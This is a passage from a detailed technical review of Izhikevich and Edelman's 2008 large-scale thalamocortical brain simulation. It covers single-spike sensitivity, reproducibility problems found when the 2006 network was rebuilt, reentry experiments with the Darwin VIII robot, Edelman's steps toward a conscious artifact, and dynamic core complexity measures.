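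In seven experiments, the researchers stimulated up to ten neurons in turn and trained a computer program to identify the stimulated neuron from the activity of the others. The program was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 25 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy fell quickly once the stimulation ended. This fits the claim that the cortex loses information about past activity, but it shows that a few spikes from one neuron leave a recognizable pattern while the network is responding to them.

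Ribeiro and colleagues could reproduce their results in a simulation of 90,000 excitatory units when each spike led to about one more. In this condition, known as criticality, activity neither dies out quickly nor grows without limit. London's group estimated a figure of 28 rather than one, but for real cortex, where inhibition soon cancels part of the growth. The simulation had no inhibitory units, so a figure well above one would have made activity spread until it saturated the network. In a network with inhibition, one extra spike can add some spikes and prevent others, so it can change many spikes while leaving their total almost the same.

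Inhibition may also contain a disturbance close to its source. One study examined layer 2/3, where Izhikevich and Edelman added their spike. According to its abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Keeping the Excitement Under Control*, a single excitatory input in living animals had little effect on the firing of other excitatory neurons but triggered precisely timed spikes in one class of inhibitory neuron, which then inhibited the surrounding excitatory cells. ECN Berlin quotes Poulet, whose laboratory did the work, as saying that researchers had not seen this kind of damping in response to a single spike before. The 2008 model has inhibitory basket cells, but its inhibition did not stop an extra spike from spreading.

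### Rats that detect the activity of one neuron

Izhikevich and Edelman cite two experiments on touch to support the view that every spike matters. In one, people could feel the electrical stimulation of a single nerve fibre that carries touch signals. This shows that the brain can use a very small input. But the fibre lies outside the brain and its signals always come from the same patch of skin, which gives them a fixed meaning that a spike added in the middle of the cortex lacks.

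The other experiment, by Houweling and Brecht, is closer to the simulation. They trained rats to respond to a weak electrical stimulus in the barrel cortex, then used an electrode next to a single neuron to make that neuron fire a short train of spikes. The rats responded more often in these trials than in trials without stimulation. However, stimulation caused a response in only about 5 per cent of trials on average, and the reaction times were long and variable.

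The experiment shows that one neuron's activity can affect behaviour, but not that every spike does, because the neuron fired a whole train of spikes and the rats had already learned to attend to stimulation in that area. Stimulating cells that were probably excitatory made the rats only slightly more likely to respond, while stimulating cells that were probably inhibitory had stronger and more variable effects. In the 2008 model, by contrast, cell type made no significant difference to the divergence. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* adds that stimulating single cells in the thalamus did not produce the behavioural effect. These differences would be hard to explain if sensitivity to disturbance were enough for detection.

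Detection depends on how other neurons process the activity. In *Optimal detection of single-cell stimulation in large random networks of integrate-and-fire neurons*, Bernardi and Lindner (2017) simulated a random network of realistic size and added a simple mechanism to detect the stimulation of one cell. The mechanism matched the rats' detection rate if it gave slightly more weight to particular neurons. This extra weight represented the effect of training.

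The network also has to be steady enough for the signal to stand out. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* describes one arrangement that achieves this, in which neurons with many incoming connections tend to have few outgoing ones. The rats' behaviour therefore supports the view that single neurons can matter, but it is weak evidence for the sensitivity of the 2008 model, where a spike anywhere eventually changes the activity of the whole network.

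### Adding noise and input

A living cortex is always noisy. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that, at one type of connection between layer 5 pyramidal cells, a spike makes a synapse release transmitter about half the time in brain slices but only about 10 per cent of the time in a living brain. Synapses also sometimes release transmitter without a spike, which produces small responses called minis.

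When two runs of the circuit started from the same state but had different random noise, the average difference between the neurons' voltages passed half of its final value within 20 milliseconds. This was faster than the divergence after a single added spike. Most of the effect came from the unreliable synapses, and random behaviour in ion channels added little. The difference between runs was smaller when the neurons could not affect one another, so it came partly from the network amplifying the noise.

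The minis that Izhikevich and Edelman used to prepare their model would have had a similar effect. At one per synapse per second, almost half a billion synapses produce nearly 200 million minis in 400 milliseconds. Even if most of them fade, two runs with different minis would diverge without an added spike, so if someone did add one, it would be impossible to tell which later changes it caused. The noiseless test shows how the network tends to amplify disturbances, but it cannot show that a particular spike makes a recognizable difference in a brain where synapses fail all the time.

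Nolte and colleagues also gave their circuit realistic input from the thalamus, based on recordings from anaesthetized rats during whisker movements. They repeated the same input 30 times with different noise each time, and some neurons fired at almost exactly the same moments in every trial. The circuit was still chaotic, since two runs from an identical state drifted apart about as quickly as they did without the input. But the runs drifted only as far apart as any two responses to the same input, and those responses were more alike than two stretches of spontaneous activity.

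The reliable timing depended on signals between cortical neurons as well as on thalamic input. The thalamic input made up only 7 per cent of the connections onto neurons in layer 4 and less in the layers below. When the researchers kept this input but replaced the signals between cortical neurons with recordings of spontaneous activity, most of the reliable timing disappeared. The connections that amplify noise in a resting circuit therefore also help to produce precise responses when input arrives. This reliability is an upper limit, because the thalamic spikes were identical in every trial. The researchers claim only that the cortex can use precise spike times, not that it generally does.

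Recordings from awake mice support the idea that input can make firing reliable. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded excitatory neurons while mice touched objects with their whiskers, in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came in brief, millisecond-scale periods after a touch began. The number of spikes varied less from touch to touch than a Poisson process would predict, and the variation was often the smallest possible.

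The 400-millisecond result comes from a simulated cortex with no sensory input or noise, so it doesn't show whether spike timing matters in a working cortex. A more relevant test would be to start the 2008 model from several different states, turn the minis back on and give the thalamus the same sequence of spikes each time. If some neurons fired at the same moments in every run, individual spikes could carry information about the input despite the chaos. But if only the average rates matched, the statistical reading would suit this model better.

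## Whether the simulation can be repeated

*Reproducing Polychronization* (Pauli, Weidel and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways to repeat a simulation. In a replication, a new team runs the original program. In a reproduction, the team writes its own program from the published description and checks whether it gets the same results. Nobody outside the Neurosciences Institute can replicate the 2008 model without the code, and no public copy seems to exist. ModelDB, a database of neuroscience models, lists 35 works that cite the 2008 paper but has no program for the model.

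Izhikevich and Edelman offered to provide, on request, the materials needed to reproduce their results. Pauli's group argues that this is not an adequate way to share code, and the 2008 model supports their argument, since Izhikevich left academic research years ago.

### What a rebuilder has and lacks

According to the main text, the paper's appendix contains the parameters of each cell type, constants for short-term plasticity, a matrix of cortical connections, the spread of axons within each layer, and methods for calculating field potentials and fMRI signals. Izhikevich and Edelman also gave a web address for one of their two brain scans, but not for the scan of Izhikevich's own brain.

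The equations for single neurons are the easiest part of the model to obtain. Gleeson (2015) describes open versions of Izhikevich's neuron for several simulators. Their results were generally equal or similar to the originals, although a few features were hard to reproduce. *Engineering a thalamo-cortico-thalamic circuit on SpiNNaker* describes a smaller model that took its proportions of cortical cell types partly from Izhikevich and Edelman's 2008 model but left out layer 1.

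The numerical method is less certain. The application for supercomputer time listed in Grantome describes a C++ program that used the forward Euler method, which multiplies the current rate of change by the time step and adds the result to the old value. The paper describes a C program and does not name the method in its main text. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the program.

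A student who tried to rebuild the model for a bachelor's thesis asked other users of the simulation program Brian for help. After reading the paper and appendix repeatedly, the student could not find how the dendritic compartments connect, for example whether the dendrites of layer 4 pyramidal cells branch like a tree. The arrangement matters because twelve compartments in a single chain would weaken a distant input far more than twelve compartments attached directly to the cell body.

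The student also could not tell whether the appendix gave enough information to reconstruct the connections between brain regions. The scan would not solve this, because it does not show the direction of the connections. The student emailed Izhikevich, got no reply and gave up. This was one person's attempt, and the student was far from sure that the information was missing.

Another Brian user agreed that the published description was probably not enough to reproduce the model and advised against trying. The user found the model technically impressive but doubted that it had much scientific value. That doubt is fair for the regional beta rhythms and the fMRI map, the results that depend most on the human wiring, because nobody can rerun the model to find out what caused them. It is less fair to the project as a whole, because Izhikevich and Edelman showed that one simulation could combine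 many cortical areas, a thalamus, active dendrites and plasticity, and later modellers could learn from the design without having the code.

### Rebuilding a smaller network

Izhikevich published the code for his 2006 network of 1,000 neurons, which was unusual at the time and let other researchers find problems in it. Pauli and colleagues stress that they could have chosen almost any study with public code, and that their own earlier work did not meet the standards they propose.

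They made small changes so that the C++ program would compile, then ran it for five hours of model time and found 4,305 polychronous groups. They then rebuilt the network in NEST, a widely used simulator for spiking networks, with access to the original code. Ten runs of the rebuilt network produced only five groups in total, and the strong gamma rhythm had disappeared.

Much of the difference came from details rarely reported in papers. The original program's STDP rule paired each spike only with the nearest one in time, while NEST's paired it with all the others. The original also processed incoming spikes at the start of a time step and NEST at the end, which shifted them by a millisecond. When two connected neurons fired at the same moment, one program strengthened the synapse before weakening it, and the other did the reverse.

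After the researchers removed these differences, the two programs could produce identical spikes for several simulated hours before diverging completely. The remaining cause was the computer's rounding after each operation, which can make 0.04v² + 5v and (0.04v + 5)v differ in the last digit even though they are algebraically equal. The programs agreed for the full five hours only after the researchers copied the original order of operations.

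The group then ran the matched program 100 times with different random numbers. In 87 runs the network settled into a gamma rhythm of about 60 cycles per second. In the other 13 the rhythm was about 40, a second state that Izhikevich had not reported. They also wrote a version that kept the same concepts but used its own random number routines and more standard calculations for the synapses. In that version, 14 runs settled into the faster rhythm and 86 into the slower one. Most of the 2008 results come from a single saved state, so the larger model could also have had a second state that its makers never saw.

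#### How the time step changed the results

The 2006 program updated each neuron once per millisecond, with the voltage calculated in two half-steps. This is too coarse for the steep rise of a spike. The network used an older form of Izhikevich's voltage equation:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

Suppose the voltage is 25 millivolts, just below the 30 at which the program registers a spike, and ignore u and I. The rate of change is 25 + 125 + 140 = 290 millivolts per millisecond, so the first half-step raises the voltage by 145, to 170 millivolts. At that voltage the rate is 2,146, and the second half-step raises it to 1,243 millivolts. Pauli's group saw values of around 1,000.

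The program resets the voltage after the spike, but the error remains in the recovery variable u. For an excitatory cell, u changes by 0.02(0.2v − u) at each step, so a voltage of 1,243 adds about 5 to it. This is large compared with the 8 that the model adds to u at every spike, and it makes the cell take too long to fire again.

The 2008 model probably had a milder version of this problem. With the textbook pyramidal cell and a half-millisecond step, the voltage can overshoot the top of the spike by at most about 25 millivolts, though the model's own cells have different parameters.

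Pauli and colleagues tested how the time step affected the whole network. In one version, they calculated the voltage every 0.1 milliseconds but still allowed spikes only once per millisecond. In another, they used 0.1 milliseconds for both.

| Version | Polychronous groups (typical run) | Spikes per second | Coefficient of variation | Strongest rhythm (cycles per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,300 | 3.28 | 0.39 | About 40 |
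| Finer voltage calculation only | 13,000 | 2.73 | 0.43 | About 27 |
| Finer calculation and finer spike times | 151 | 2.84 | 0.43 | About 25 |

The rate and irregularity of firing changed little, but the number of groups rose threefold and then fell by a factor of almost 90. When a program rounds spike times to the nearest millisecond, spikes that should arrive slightly apart arrive together and are more likely to make the next neuron fire. The researchers concluded that most of the groups reported in 2006 came from this artificial synchrony.

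The count also depended on the definition of a group. Izhikevich's program counted only groups with a chain of at least seven steps from neuron to neuron. Reducing the minimum to five raised the count from 4,305 to 27,116, and increasing it to ten lowered it to 608. The comparison with chance depended on which synapses the researchers randomized. The trained network had more groups than a random one if they randomized only the strengths of synapses between excitatory neurons, but fewer if they also randomized those from excitatory to inhibitory neurons.

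These findings weaken Izhikevich and Edelman's explanation for the 2008 model's self-sustained activity, because that explanation relied partly on the 2006 study. The 2008 model used a finer time step, and a finer time step removed most of the groups in the smaller network.

#### Numerical precision

Trensch, Gutzen and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations*, rebuilt the same network on SpiNNaker, a computer with many small processors that stores numbers at limited precision. Its standard format stores the constant 0.04 as 0.03997802. With a voltage of −75 millivolts and u and I at zero, the equation should give a rate of −10 millivolts per millisecond, but SpiNNaker gave −10.12, an error large enough to delay spikes noticeably. Storing the constant with eight more binary digits reduced the error in the rate to about 0.0002.

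The team also improved the original C program by dividing each millisecond into 16 steps and checking for a spike after each one. This reduced the number of polychronous groups by about 34 per cent. Pauli's team had earlier made a similar change, and the number had tripled. Both teams kept spikes on a one-millisecond grid, but they handled the reset after a spike differently and used different versions of the program that counts polychronous groups. The number of groups is therefore a poor test of whether two simulations agree.

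Trensch and colleagues instead compared firing rates, the regularity of each neuron's spikes and the correlations between pairs of neurons. They measured each difference with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the values. If two versions average 2.5 and 2.7 spikes per second and the typical spread across neurons is 1 spike per second, d is 0.2, which researchers usually call small.

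After the group improved the solver and the precision, the rates and correlations agreed well, but the neurons on SpiNNaker still fired too regularly. This led the researchers to an error in the spike-detection code, which they would have missed if they had checked only rates and correlations.

### What a rebuild of the 2008 model should match

A single spike can change the whole network's activity within half a second, so new software with slightly different rounding could not reproduce the original spike for spike and could only match its statistics. Cohen's d would be a good measure of the match, but it requires the spread of the values, and the main text of the 2008 paper mostly gives averages and ranges. The tolerances below are therefore suggestions based on the precision of the published figures.

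| Statistic | Published result | Suggested tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Activity after minis stop | Continues for 30 minutes | Same result in at least 18 of 20 runs |
| Pyramidal and non-basket cells | 2–3 spikes per second | Average of 1.5–3.5 |
| Basket cells outside layer 5 | 7 spikes per second in layers 2/3 and 4; 8 in layer 6 | Within 20% |
| Basket cells in layer 5 | More than 20 spikes per second | Average of 20–30, and the highest of any layer |
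| Irregularity of pyramidal and non-basket cells | Looks like a Poisson process | Coefficient of variation of 0.8–1.2 |
| Rhythms of the whole network | 1–3 and about 10 cycles per second | Peaks at 1–3 and 8–12 |
| Local gamma | 40–50 cycles per second | Peak at 38–52 |
| Regional beta | About 20 cycles per second in motor and somatosensory areas | Peak at 18–22, stronger there than elsewhere |
| Waves | About 0.1 metres per second, up to a centimetre across | Speed of 0.05–0.2; largest width of 0.5–1.5 centimetres |
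| Divergence after one extra spike | 400 milliseconds on average | 300–500 milliseconds |
| fMRI map | Positive and negative correlations with the posterior cingulate | Same sign in at least 80% of the regions coloured on the published map |

The 20 per cent tolerance for firing rates allows for ordinary numerical differences, since the finer time steps changed the average rate in the 2006 network by up to 17 per cent. The tolerances for the rhythms are narrower because the rhythm in that network slowed from about 40 to 25 cycles per second while the firing rate barely changed. Correlations between pairs of neurons would also be a useful test, but the main text gives no values for them.

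Anyone rebuilding the model would need many runs to find out whether the network has more than one state. If a second state appeared in 13 per cent of runs, as in the 2006 network, the chance of not seeing it would be about 25 per cent with ten runs and 6 per cent with twenty. On the original cluster, preparing twenty networks, each for an hour of model time, would have taken 50 days.

### Public models that could replace it

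The closest substitutes in scale are the macaque model by Schmidt and colleagues and the human model by Pronold and colleagues, each with more than three million neurons. The macaque model has public code but covers only visual areas. The human model represents every area of one hemisphere and, according to EBRAINS, has more than 42 billion synapses, or about 12,000 per neuron. That is roughly 25 times as many per neuron as in the 2008 model. Its local circuits vary with the anatomy of each area, unlike those of the 2008 model.

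Both models lack features that distinguished the 2008 simulation. Their neurons are single points with no dendrites, their synapses have no learning rule, and they have no thalamus. A researcher could use them to study how long-distance wiring affects rhythms or fMRI patterns, but not whether dendritic STDP keeps a network active or how the thalamus and cortex interact.

Smaller public models include a thalamus, but none of those described here covers the whole cortex. ModelDB's *A single column thalamocortical network model (Traub et al 2005)* provides code for a model that produces gamma rhythms, sleep spindles (brief bursts of rhythmic activity) and epileptic bursts. Open Source Brain, a site for shared neuroscience models, has stable versions of the Traub model's single cells for several simulators but lists the conversion of the full network as unfinished. Martynas Dervinis's model of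 absence epilepsy, from his 2016 doctoral thesis, is on GitHub. Users can run it with or without the thalamus, but they have to set some parameters from the descriptions in the thesis.

More recent work has not produced a replacement for the 2008 simulation. The 2025 thalamocortical model by Whyte and colleagues is too small, and the 2026 mouse model by Fasoli and colleagues is too simple.

The human hemisphere model was published in 2024. When EBRAINS later announced it, the researchers were still preparing the executable code, though they may have released it since. Sacha van Albada, who led the work with Johanna Senk, planned to combine more cell types, realistic spacing between neurons and brain-scale circuits in one model. Her published plan does not mention adding a thalamus, dendrites or lasting plasticity.

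## Does the model have reentry, and did Edelman ask for more?

Edelman first proposed in the late 1970s that reentry coordinates the areas of the cortex and thalamus. Finkel and Edelman (1989) described it in *Integration of distributed cortical systems by reentry* as "ongoing, parallel, recursive signaling between separate maps along ordered anatomical connections". A map here is an area whose neurons have an orderly layout. In a visual map, for example, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field.

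In *Reentry*, Edelman and Gally (2013) give a definition that is easier to check. It requires two localized populations of excitatory neurons to stimulate each other at the same time. The exchange is between populations, so a neuron doesn't need a return connection from the particular cell it excites.

### How reentry differs from feedback

Edelman and Gally distinguish reentry from feedback in the engineering sense. A thermostat, which uses feedback, compares a room's temperature with the desired one and uses the difference to control the heater. This error signal has a fixed meaning and travels along a dedicated path that the designer chose in advance.

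Reentry has no desired value and no error signal. If one area responds to colour and another to shape, the two excite each other along many fibres at once, and neither corrects the other. What the signals mean depends on experience, because synapses that have been active together grow stronger. (Other researchers call the same process "recurrent" or "recursive" signalling, or divide it into "top-down" and "bottom-up" signals.)

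*Towards neuro-inspired symbolic models of cognition* calls reentry a highly abstract concept that is hard to relate to experimental results, and claims that nobody has observed the neural events behind it. The claim is too strong as a statement about anatomy, because Edelman and Gally cite tracing studies in which most, though not all, of the tracts between cortical areas carried axons in both directions. It is more convincing as a statement about function, since two areas can have fibres running both ways without needing the exchange for anything.

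A model with reentry should therefore have many parallel fibres running in both directions between its areas, with signals travelling both ways at the same time. If reentry also coordinates distant areas, as Edelman proposed, those areas should become less coordinated when the exchange of signals stops. His definition of reentry requires only the fibres and the two-way signalling, but his theory also requires the effect on coordination.

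### Experiments on synchrony and reentry

Lumer, Edelman and Tononi (1997), in *Neural dynamics in a model of the thalamocortical system*, tested the role of synchrony by perturbing the timing of spikes. Suppose, for example, that 100 neurons fire within 2 milliseconds of one another and all excite the same cell. If the modeller shifts each spike at random by up to 10 milliseconds in either direction, the cell still receives 100 inputs, but on average only about ten arrive in any 2 milliseconds. If the cell now fires less, the timing of the inputs must have mattered.

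Perturbing spike times can show that synchrony matters, but it can't show that two-way connections produce the synchrony, because it leaves every connection in place. Testing whether they do requires removing the connections in one direction.

Edelman's group used a robot, Darwin VIII, to study the binding problem, which is how the brain combines features such as colour and shape into one object when different areas process them. Seth, McKinstry and colleagues described the work in *Visual binding through reentrant connectivity and dynamic synchronization in a brain-based device* (2004). According to a shorter paper by the same group, *Visual binding, reentry, and neuronal synchrony in a physically situated brain-based device*, the robot's simulated nervous system had 28 areas, 53,450 units and about 1.7 million connections. Each unit stood for a group of neurons and had two values, a firing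 rate and a phase. Units with similar phases counted as firing in synchrony.

The most detailed account of the experiment is in a patent by Seth, McKinstry and colleagues (2009), *Mobile brain-based device for use in a real world environment*. The robot moved around an enclosure with pairs of coloured shapes on two of its walls. Each pair contained the target, such as a red diamond, and either a red square or a green diamond, so the robot could not reliably identify the target from colour or shape alone. During training, a speaker near the target sounded as the robot approached, and the robot turned towards the sound by reflex. After 15 to 20 minutes, or about 24 approaches, the researchers switched the speakers off and measured how long the robot kept each shape in the centre of its view.

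The researchers ran the experiment with all 12 combinations of three differently wired nervous systems and four targets. The intact robots tracked their targets more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then removed some of the excitatory connections between areas, so the visual system passed signals in only one direction. Because this also reduced activity, they amplified the output of two visual areas to compensate.

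| Reentrant connections | Median correlation between the phases of different areas |
|---|---|
| Intact | 0.36 |
| Removed for testing only | 0.21 |
| Removed for training and testing | 0.17 |

Both groups of robots with missing connections tracked their targets significantly worse than the intact group. Correlation was lower in the robots that had also trained without reentry, which suggests that two-way signals helped to form coordinated circuits as well as to run them.

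This is good evidence that Darwin VIII needed its reentrant connections. It is weaker evidence about brains, because the designers gave each unit an explicit phase, whereas real neurons must synchronize through the timing of their spikes. Removing connections also changes more than the direction in which signals travel. Amplification can restore the total activity without restoring its pattern, so some of the loss may have come simply from having fewer connections. The remaining correlations of 0.21 and 0.17 show that areas can be partly coordinated without these links, perhaps because they all receive input from the same camera.

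### Fibres and traffic in the 2008 model

The 2008 model has long tracts between cortical areas and loops between the cortex and thalamus, so reentry is at least possible. But the direction of the long tracts is in doubt, because DTI can't show it and Izhikevich and Edelman don't give, in their main text, the rule they used to decide which end of a tract sends signals.

Most plausible rules would have produced two-way tracts. If the program started at each neuron and followed a nearby tract to its other end, neurons at both ends would have sent axons along it. If it chose the direction of each axon at random, a tract with n axons would run entirely one way with a probability of

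2 × (1/2)<sup>n</sup> = 2<sup>1−n</sup>

which is about 0.2 per cent for ten axons. Large numbers of one-way tracts would have appeared only if the program had chosen a single direction for each whole tract. The model therefore probably has the parallel, reciprocal fibres that reentry requires. It may even have too many, because some tracts in real brains seem to run only one way.

If the model has fibres running both ways between two areas, they carry spikes both ways. At the low firing rates of the model's pyramidal cells, two areas with 50 axons in each direction would exchange about 12 spikes each way every tenth of a second. A single spike usually has little effect on the receiving neuron, so counting spikes would overstate how strongly the areas influence each other. But only the network's own spikes keep it active, so some of them must affect the neurons they reach.

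It is unknown whether distant areas depend on this exchange. Izhikevich and Edelman report no run in which they cut the tracts or made them one-way, and they mention lesions only as a future use of the model. Their map of slow fMRI correlations shows that activity in distant regions can rise and fall together, but this could also happen if one region drove the other or if both followed a third. The local gamma rhythms were out of phase with one another, so they aren't evidence of dependence either.

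### Testing whether the exchange matters

Cutting half the tracts would be a poor test. The network has no outside input, so areas that lost many connections might fall silent, and silent areas can't be coordinated. A better method would keep the number of incoming spikes the same and change only whether they depend on the receiving area's activity. Nolte and colleagues did something similar when they played recorded spikes back to single neurons in the Blue Brain circuit.

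For two connected areas, A and B, the modeller would run four versions from the same saved state. Each area would receive either live spikes from the other area or a recording of that other area's spikes from a different run, and the four versions would cover every combination. Suitable recordings are easy to produce, because after one extra spike the network soon follows a different course with similar overall statistics. The recordings of A and B would need to come from separate runs. Otherwise the recordings would be related, and A and B could seem coordinated with no live exchange between them.

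The modeller would then measure coherence, which is 1 if two signals keep a perfectly constant relationship at a given frequency and 0 if they have none. The values here are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Version | Signals from A to B | Signals from B to A | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | Live | Live | 0.50 |
| A influences B | Live | Recorded | 0.20 |
| B influences A | Recorded | Live | 0.20 |
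| No direct exchange | Recorded | Recorded | 0.10 |

Even without a direct exchange, some coherence could remain because signals can travel through other areas or the thalamus. Each one-way influence adds 0.10 to that baseline. If the two influences simply added up, the two-way version would reach 0.30. The extra coherence is

0.50 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.20

A clearly positive value across many pairs of areas and several saved states would be strong evidence that the mutual exchange coordinates the areas. Values near zero would mean that one-way influences explain the coordination, even though the model has fibres in both directions. Coherence isn't exactly additive, so a small positive value would be weak evidence.

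Long tracts between frontal and parietal areas would be a sensible place to start. The fibres between the hemispheres would be a poor choice, because people born without an intact connection there can function almost normally, as Edelman and Gally note. The same method would work for the thalamic loops, with a patch of cortex as A and its thalamic nucleus as B.

STDP should be off during these runs, so that the synapses don't adapt to the recordings. On the original cluster, ten one-minute runs of each version would take 40 hours per pair of areas. Testing whether reentry also shapes the network as it develops, as it seems to have done in Darwin VIII, would require repeating the preparatory hour with one-way traffic, which would take 60 hours per run.

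### What Edelman's theory adds to reentry

A positive result would still leave most of Edelman's theory of consciousness untested. In his interview with Kruglinski for Discover, he separated primary consciousness, which he thought many animals have, from the higher-order consciousness of humans. Primary consciousness, which he called "the remembered present", is the experience of a single, unified scene lasting a few seconds at most. A dog has this experience, but without language it can't tell itself a story about its past or plan a distant future. People can do both, and they are also conscious of being conscious.

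Primary consciousness needs two abilities. One is perceptual categorization, by which an animal sorts ambiguous signals into categories without being given labels. The other is a memory shaped by value, which records what was good or bad for the animal. Reentry connects the two, so that past experience affects how the animal perceives what is in front of it. Edelman dated this connection to about 250 million years ago, around the origin of birds and mammals.

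Edelman gave the example of two animals that hear a whooshing sound at dusk, like a tiger moving through grass. One only receives the signals, while the other combines them into the image of a tiger and runs. On this theory, a brain with reentry but nothing to categorize and no memory of what matters to it would lack the contents of a conscious scene.

The 2008 model is close to that condition. It has no senses and therefore no perceptual categories, and neither the noise that shaped its synapses nor its simulated dopamine was related to reward. According to the paper, the model has one standard cortical circuit and nothing beneath the cortex except the thalamus. This contradicts Friedman's statement that it also includes circuits of the hippocampus, which would be relevant to memory.

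Darwin VIII came closer to the theory in this respect, although it had about one unit for every twenty neurons in the 2008 model. It learned to tell objects apart, and the objects acquired value for it. Early in training, the area that signalled value responded only when the tone sounded, but later it responded as soon as the target came into view. The 2008 model has far more realistic neurons and anatomy, but it never encountered an object that it could learn to prefer.

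### The 2006 roadmap

At a meeting at the Neurosciences Institute in 2006, Edelman also listed ten steps towards a conscious machine, which he called a conscious artifact. Jeffrey Krichmar, who built robots at the institute, took notes, and Izhikevich, who was also present, told him to keep the page.

Krichmar (2021) published the list in *Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact*, with his own interpretation of each step. As far as he knew, Edelman had never published it. Krichmar warns that his memory may be wrong after 15 years, and he could only guess what Edelman had meant by some of the steps. The headings in his notebook are therefore more reliable than his explanations of them.

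| Step | What it involves, according to Krichmar | The 2008 model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reentrant architecture | Two-way links between groups of neurons, with experience selecting the associations | Partly: the links are probably there, but the network had no experience of the world |
| 2. Thalamocortical system | A detailed thalamus and cortex whose interaction supports conscious thought | Largely: this was the model's main purpose |
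| 3. Value systems | Signals such as hunger, fear and reward that change synapses and behaviour | Partly: it has simulated dopamine, but no rewarding events or behaviour |
| 4. Phenotype | A flexible body that can sense its own position | No |
| 5. Motor control | Selecting actions and checking their results against what the brain expected | No |
| 6. Generalization in learning and memory | Using what it learned in one task to perform another | No |
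| 7. Communication | Reporting its state and intentions to another device | No |
| 8. Thought | Probably mental simulation and imagination | No |
| 9. Language | Accurate reports that reflect a sense of its body and self | No |
| 10. Kindergarten | Learning from a teacher through a series of lessons | No |

For motor control, Edelman emphasized the efference copy, a copy of each movement command that the brain keeps. If a robot commands its arm to rise and then senses it rising, it can infer from the match that it caused the movement. Krichmar thought this could give a machine a sense of its own body. Edelman also singled out the basal ganglia, which are deep brain structures that help to select actions and are missing from the 2008 model. He considered sequences of actions an early step towards language.

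Touch mattered more to Edelman than the other senses. Krichmar's page ends with Edelman's remark that "any sensor will do, but need haptics", meaning that the machine must have a sense of touch. Two practical notes concern computer power and the minimum number of neurons, though Krichmar wasn't sure what the second meant.

Only some of the ten steps are requirements for primary consciousness. Edelman thought that dogs are conscious without language, so the model's lack of language counts only against higher-order consciousness. Communication and language would also help researchers, who have little evidence of what a machine experiences if it can't report anything. The model's lack of a body, senses and value-based memory is a more serious problem, because Edelman's account of primary consciousness depends on what an animal perceives and what matters to it.

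Krichmar cites the 2008 model under the second of the ten steps and credits it with showing how groups of neurons form through plasticity. That is generous, because the 2008 paper doesn't count such groups, although the team's 2004 study did. He also judged that, as of 2021, nobody had adequately completed any of the steps or combined them in one system.

Edelman apparently meant to continue the project beyond this model. Krichmar left the Institute in 2008, the year the model was published, and writes that Edelman and several colleagues began working "in earnest" on a conscious artifact after he left. They made progress with robots that learned sequences and used mental images. In 2009 Edelman told Friedman that his group had built a computer small enough to fit inside a robot and more powerful than the group's cluster. He wanted it partly to add regional differences to the model's cortex.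 The computer would have helped with two of the model's main limitations, its uniform local circuits and its lack of a body.

### Edelman's claims in Discover

In the Discover interview, Edelman named three properties of the model that he considered necessary for a conscious artifact: activity of its own, beta and gamma waves, and a resting state.

The model does sustain its own activity, after half an hour of random input that prepared the network. Edelman contrasted it with his earlier robots, whose simulated brains "went dark" between signals. He said the new brain was "already speaking to itself", which he considered very important for consciousness. Spikes can keep a network active without coordinating its distant areas, so sustained activity does not establish the reentry that his metaphor suggests. Destexhe's network of only 20 thalamic cells also sustained its own activity, so this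 property alone is weak evidence of consciousness.

He was less accurate about the waves. He compared the model's beta and gamma activity with what an EEG would show. But the beta was regional and the gamma local, so an EEG of the whole network would mainly have shown delta and alpha, which he didn't mention.

Edelman used "resting state" to mean that the neurons' activity drifts back and forth when nothing stimulates the network, as it does in people who aren't thinking about anything in particular. He was probably referring to the slow fluctuations in the simulated fMRI signal. But the paper reports no run in which the model received a stimulus or performed a task. Without that comparison, one can't tell whether the network has a distinct resting state that input would interrupt or would behave much the same with input.

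He also said that the model's anatomy was equivalent to that of a cat's brain. This is true of its local circuits, but its long-distance tracts, on which reentry between distant areas depends, are human.

In the same interview, Edelman explained how scientists might recognize a conscious artifact. It would report to them in some kind of language while they kept changing the test without telling it what they were testing. If it responded appropriately to every change, they could be fairly confident that it was conscious. The 2008 model can't take such a test because it has no senses and no means of answering.

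## Does the activity form a dynamic core?

The 2008 model cannot report anything, but researchers could still measure its activity. In 1998, Tononi and Edelman had proposed what to look for. *Consciousness and complexity* (Sarasso, Casali and colleagues, 2021) traces their proposal to the observation, made by introspection, that every experience is a single scene and differs from a huge number of others that a person could have had. Tononi and Edelman inferred that the neural process behind experience must also be unified and highly varied.

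Tononi and Edelman's dynamic core hypothesis is that a group of neurons contributes directly to experience only if it belongs to a functional cluster, spread over the brain, that becomes highly integrated within hundreds of milliseconds. The cluster must also be highly differentiated, meaning it can take on a very large number of different states. They expected this cluster, the dynamic core, to lie largely in the thalamocortical system and its membership to keep changing.

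A dynamic core must be both integrated and differentiated. Activity in deep sleep or a generalized seizure lacks differentiation, because large areas of cortex are active together but keep repeating similar patterns. A collection of unconnected cells has a vast number of joint states, but it lacks the integration that would make it one system.

The hypothesis also predicts high complexity in a brain that has no sensory input or motor output, as when a person dreams. The model's lack of input and output therefore does not rule out a dynamic core, though it is a serious gap by the standards of Edelman's wider theory.

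### From entropy to neural complexity

The measures start from entropy, H, which is high when a system's states are varied and hard to predict. If state x occurs with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

Mutual information is the entropy that two parts of a system share. It is zero if they are independent:

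MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB)

Integration extends this to any number of units. It is the gap between the entropy they would have if they were all independent and the entropy they have together:

I(X) = Σ H(x<sub>i</sub>) − H(X)

The cluster index of a subset S divides the integration inside it by the information it shares with everything outside it:

CI(S) = I(S) / MI(S; X − S)

A functional cluster is a subset with a high index that contains no smaller subset with a higher one.

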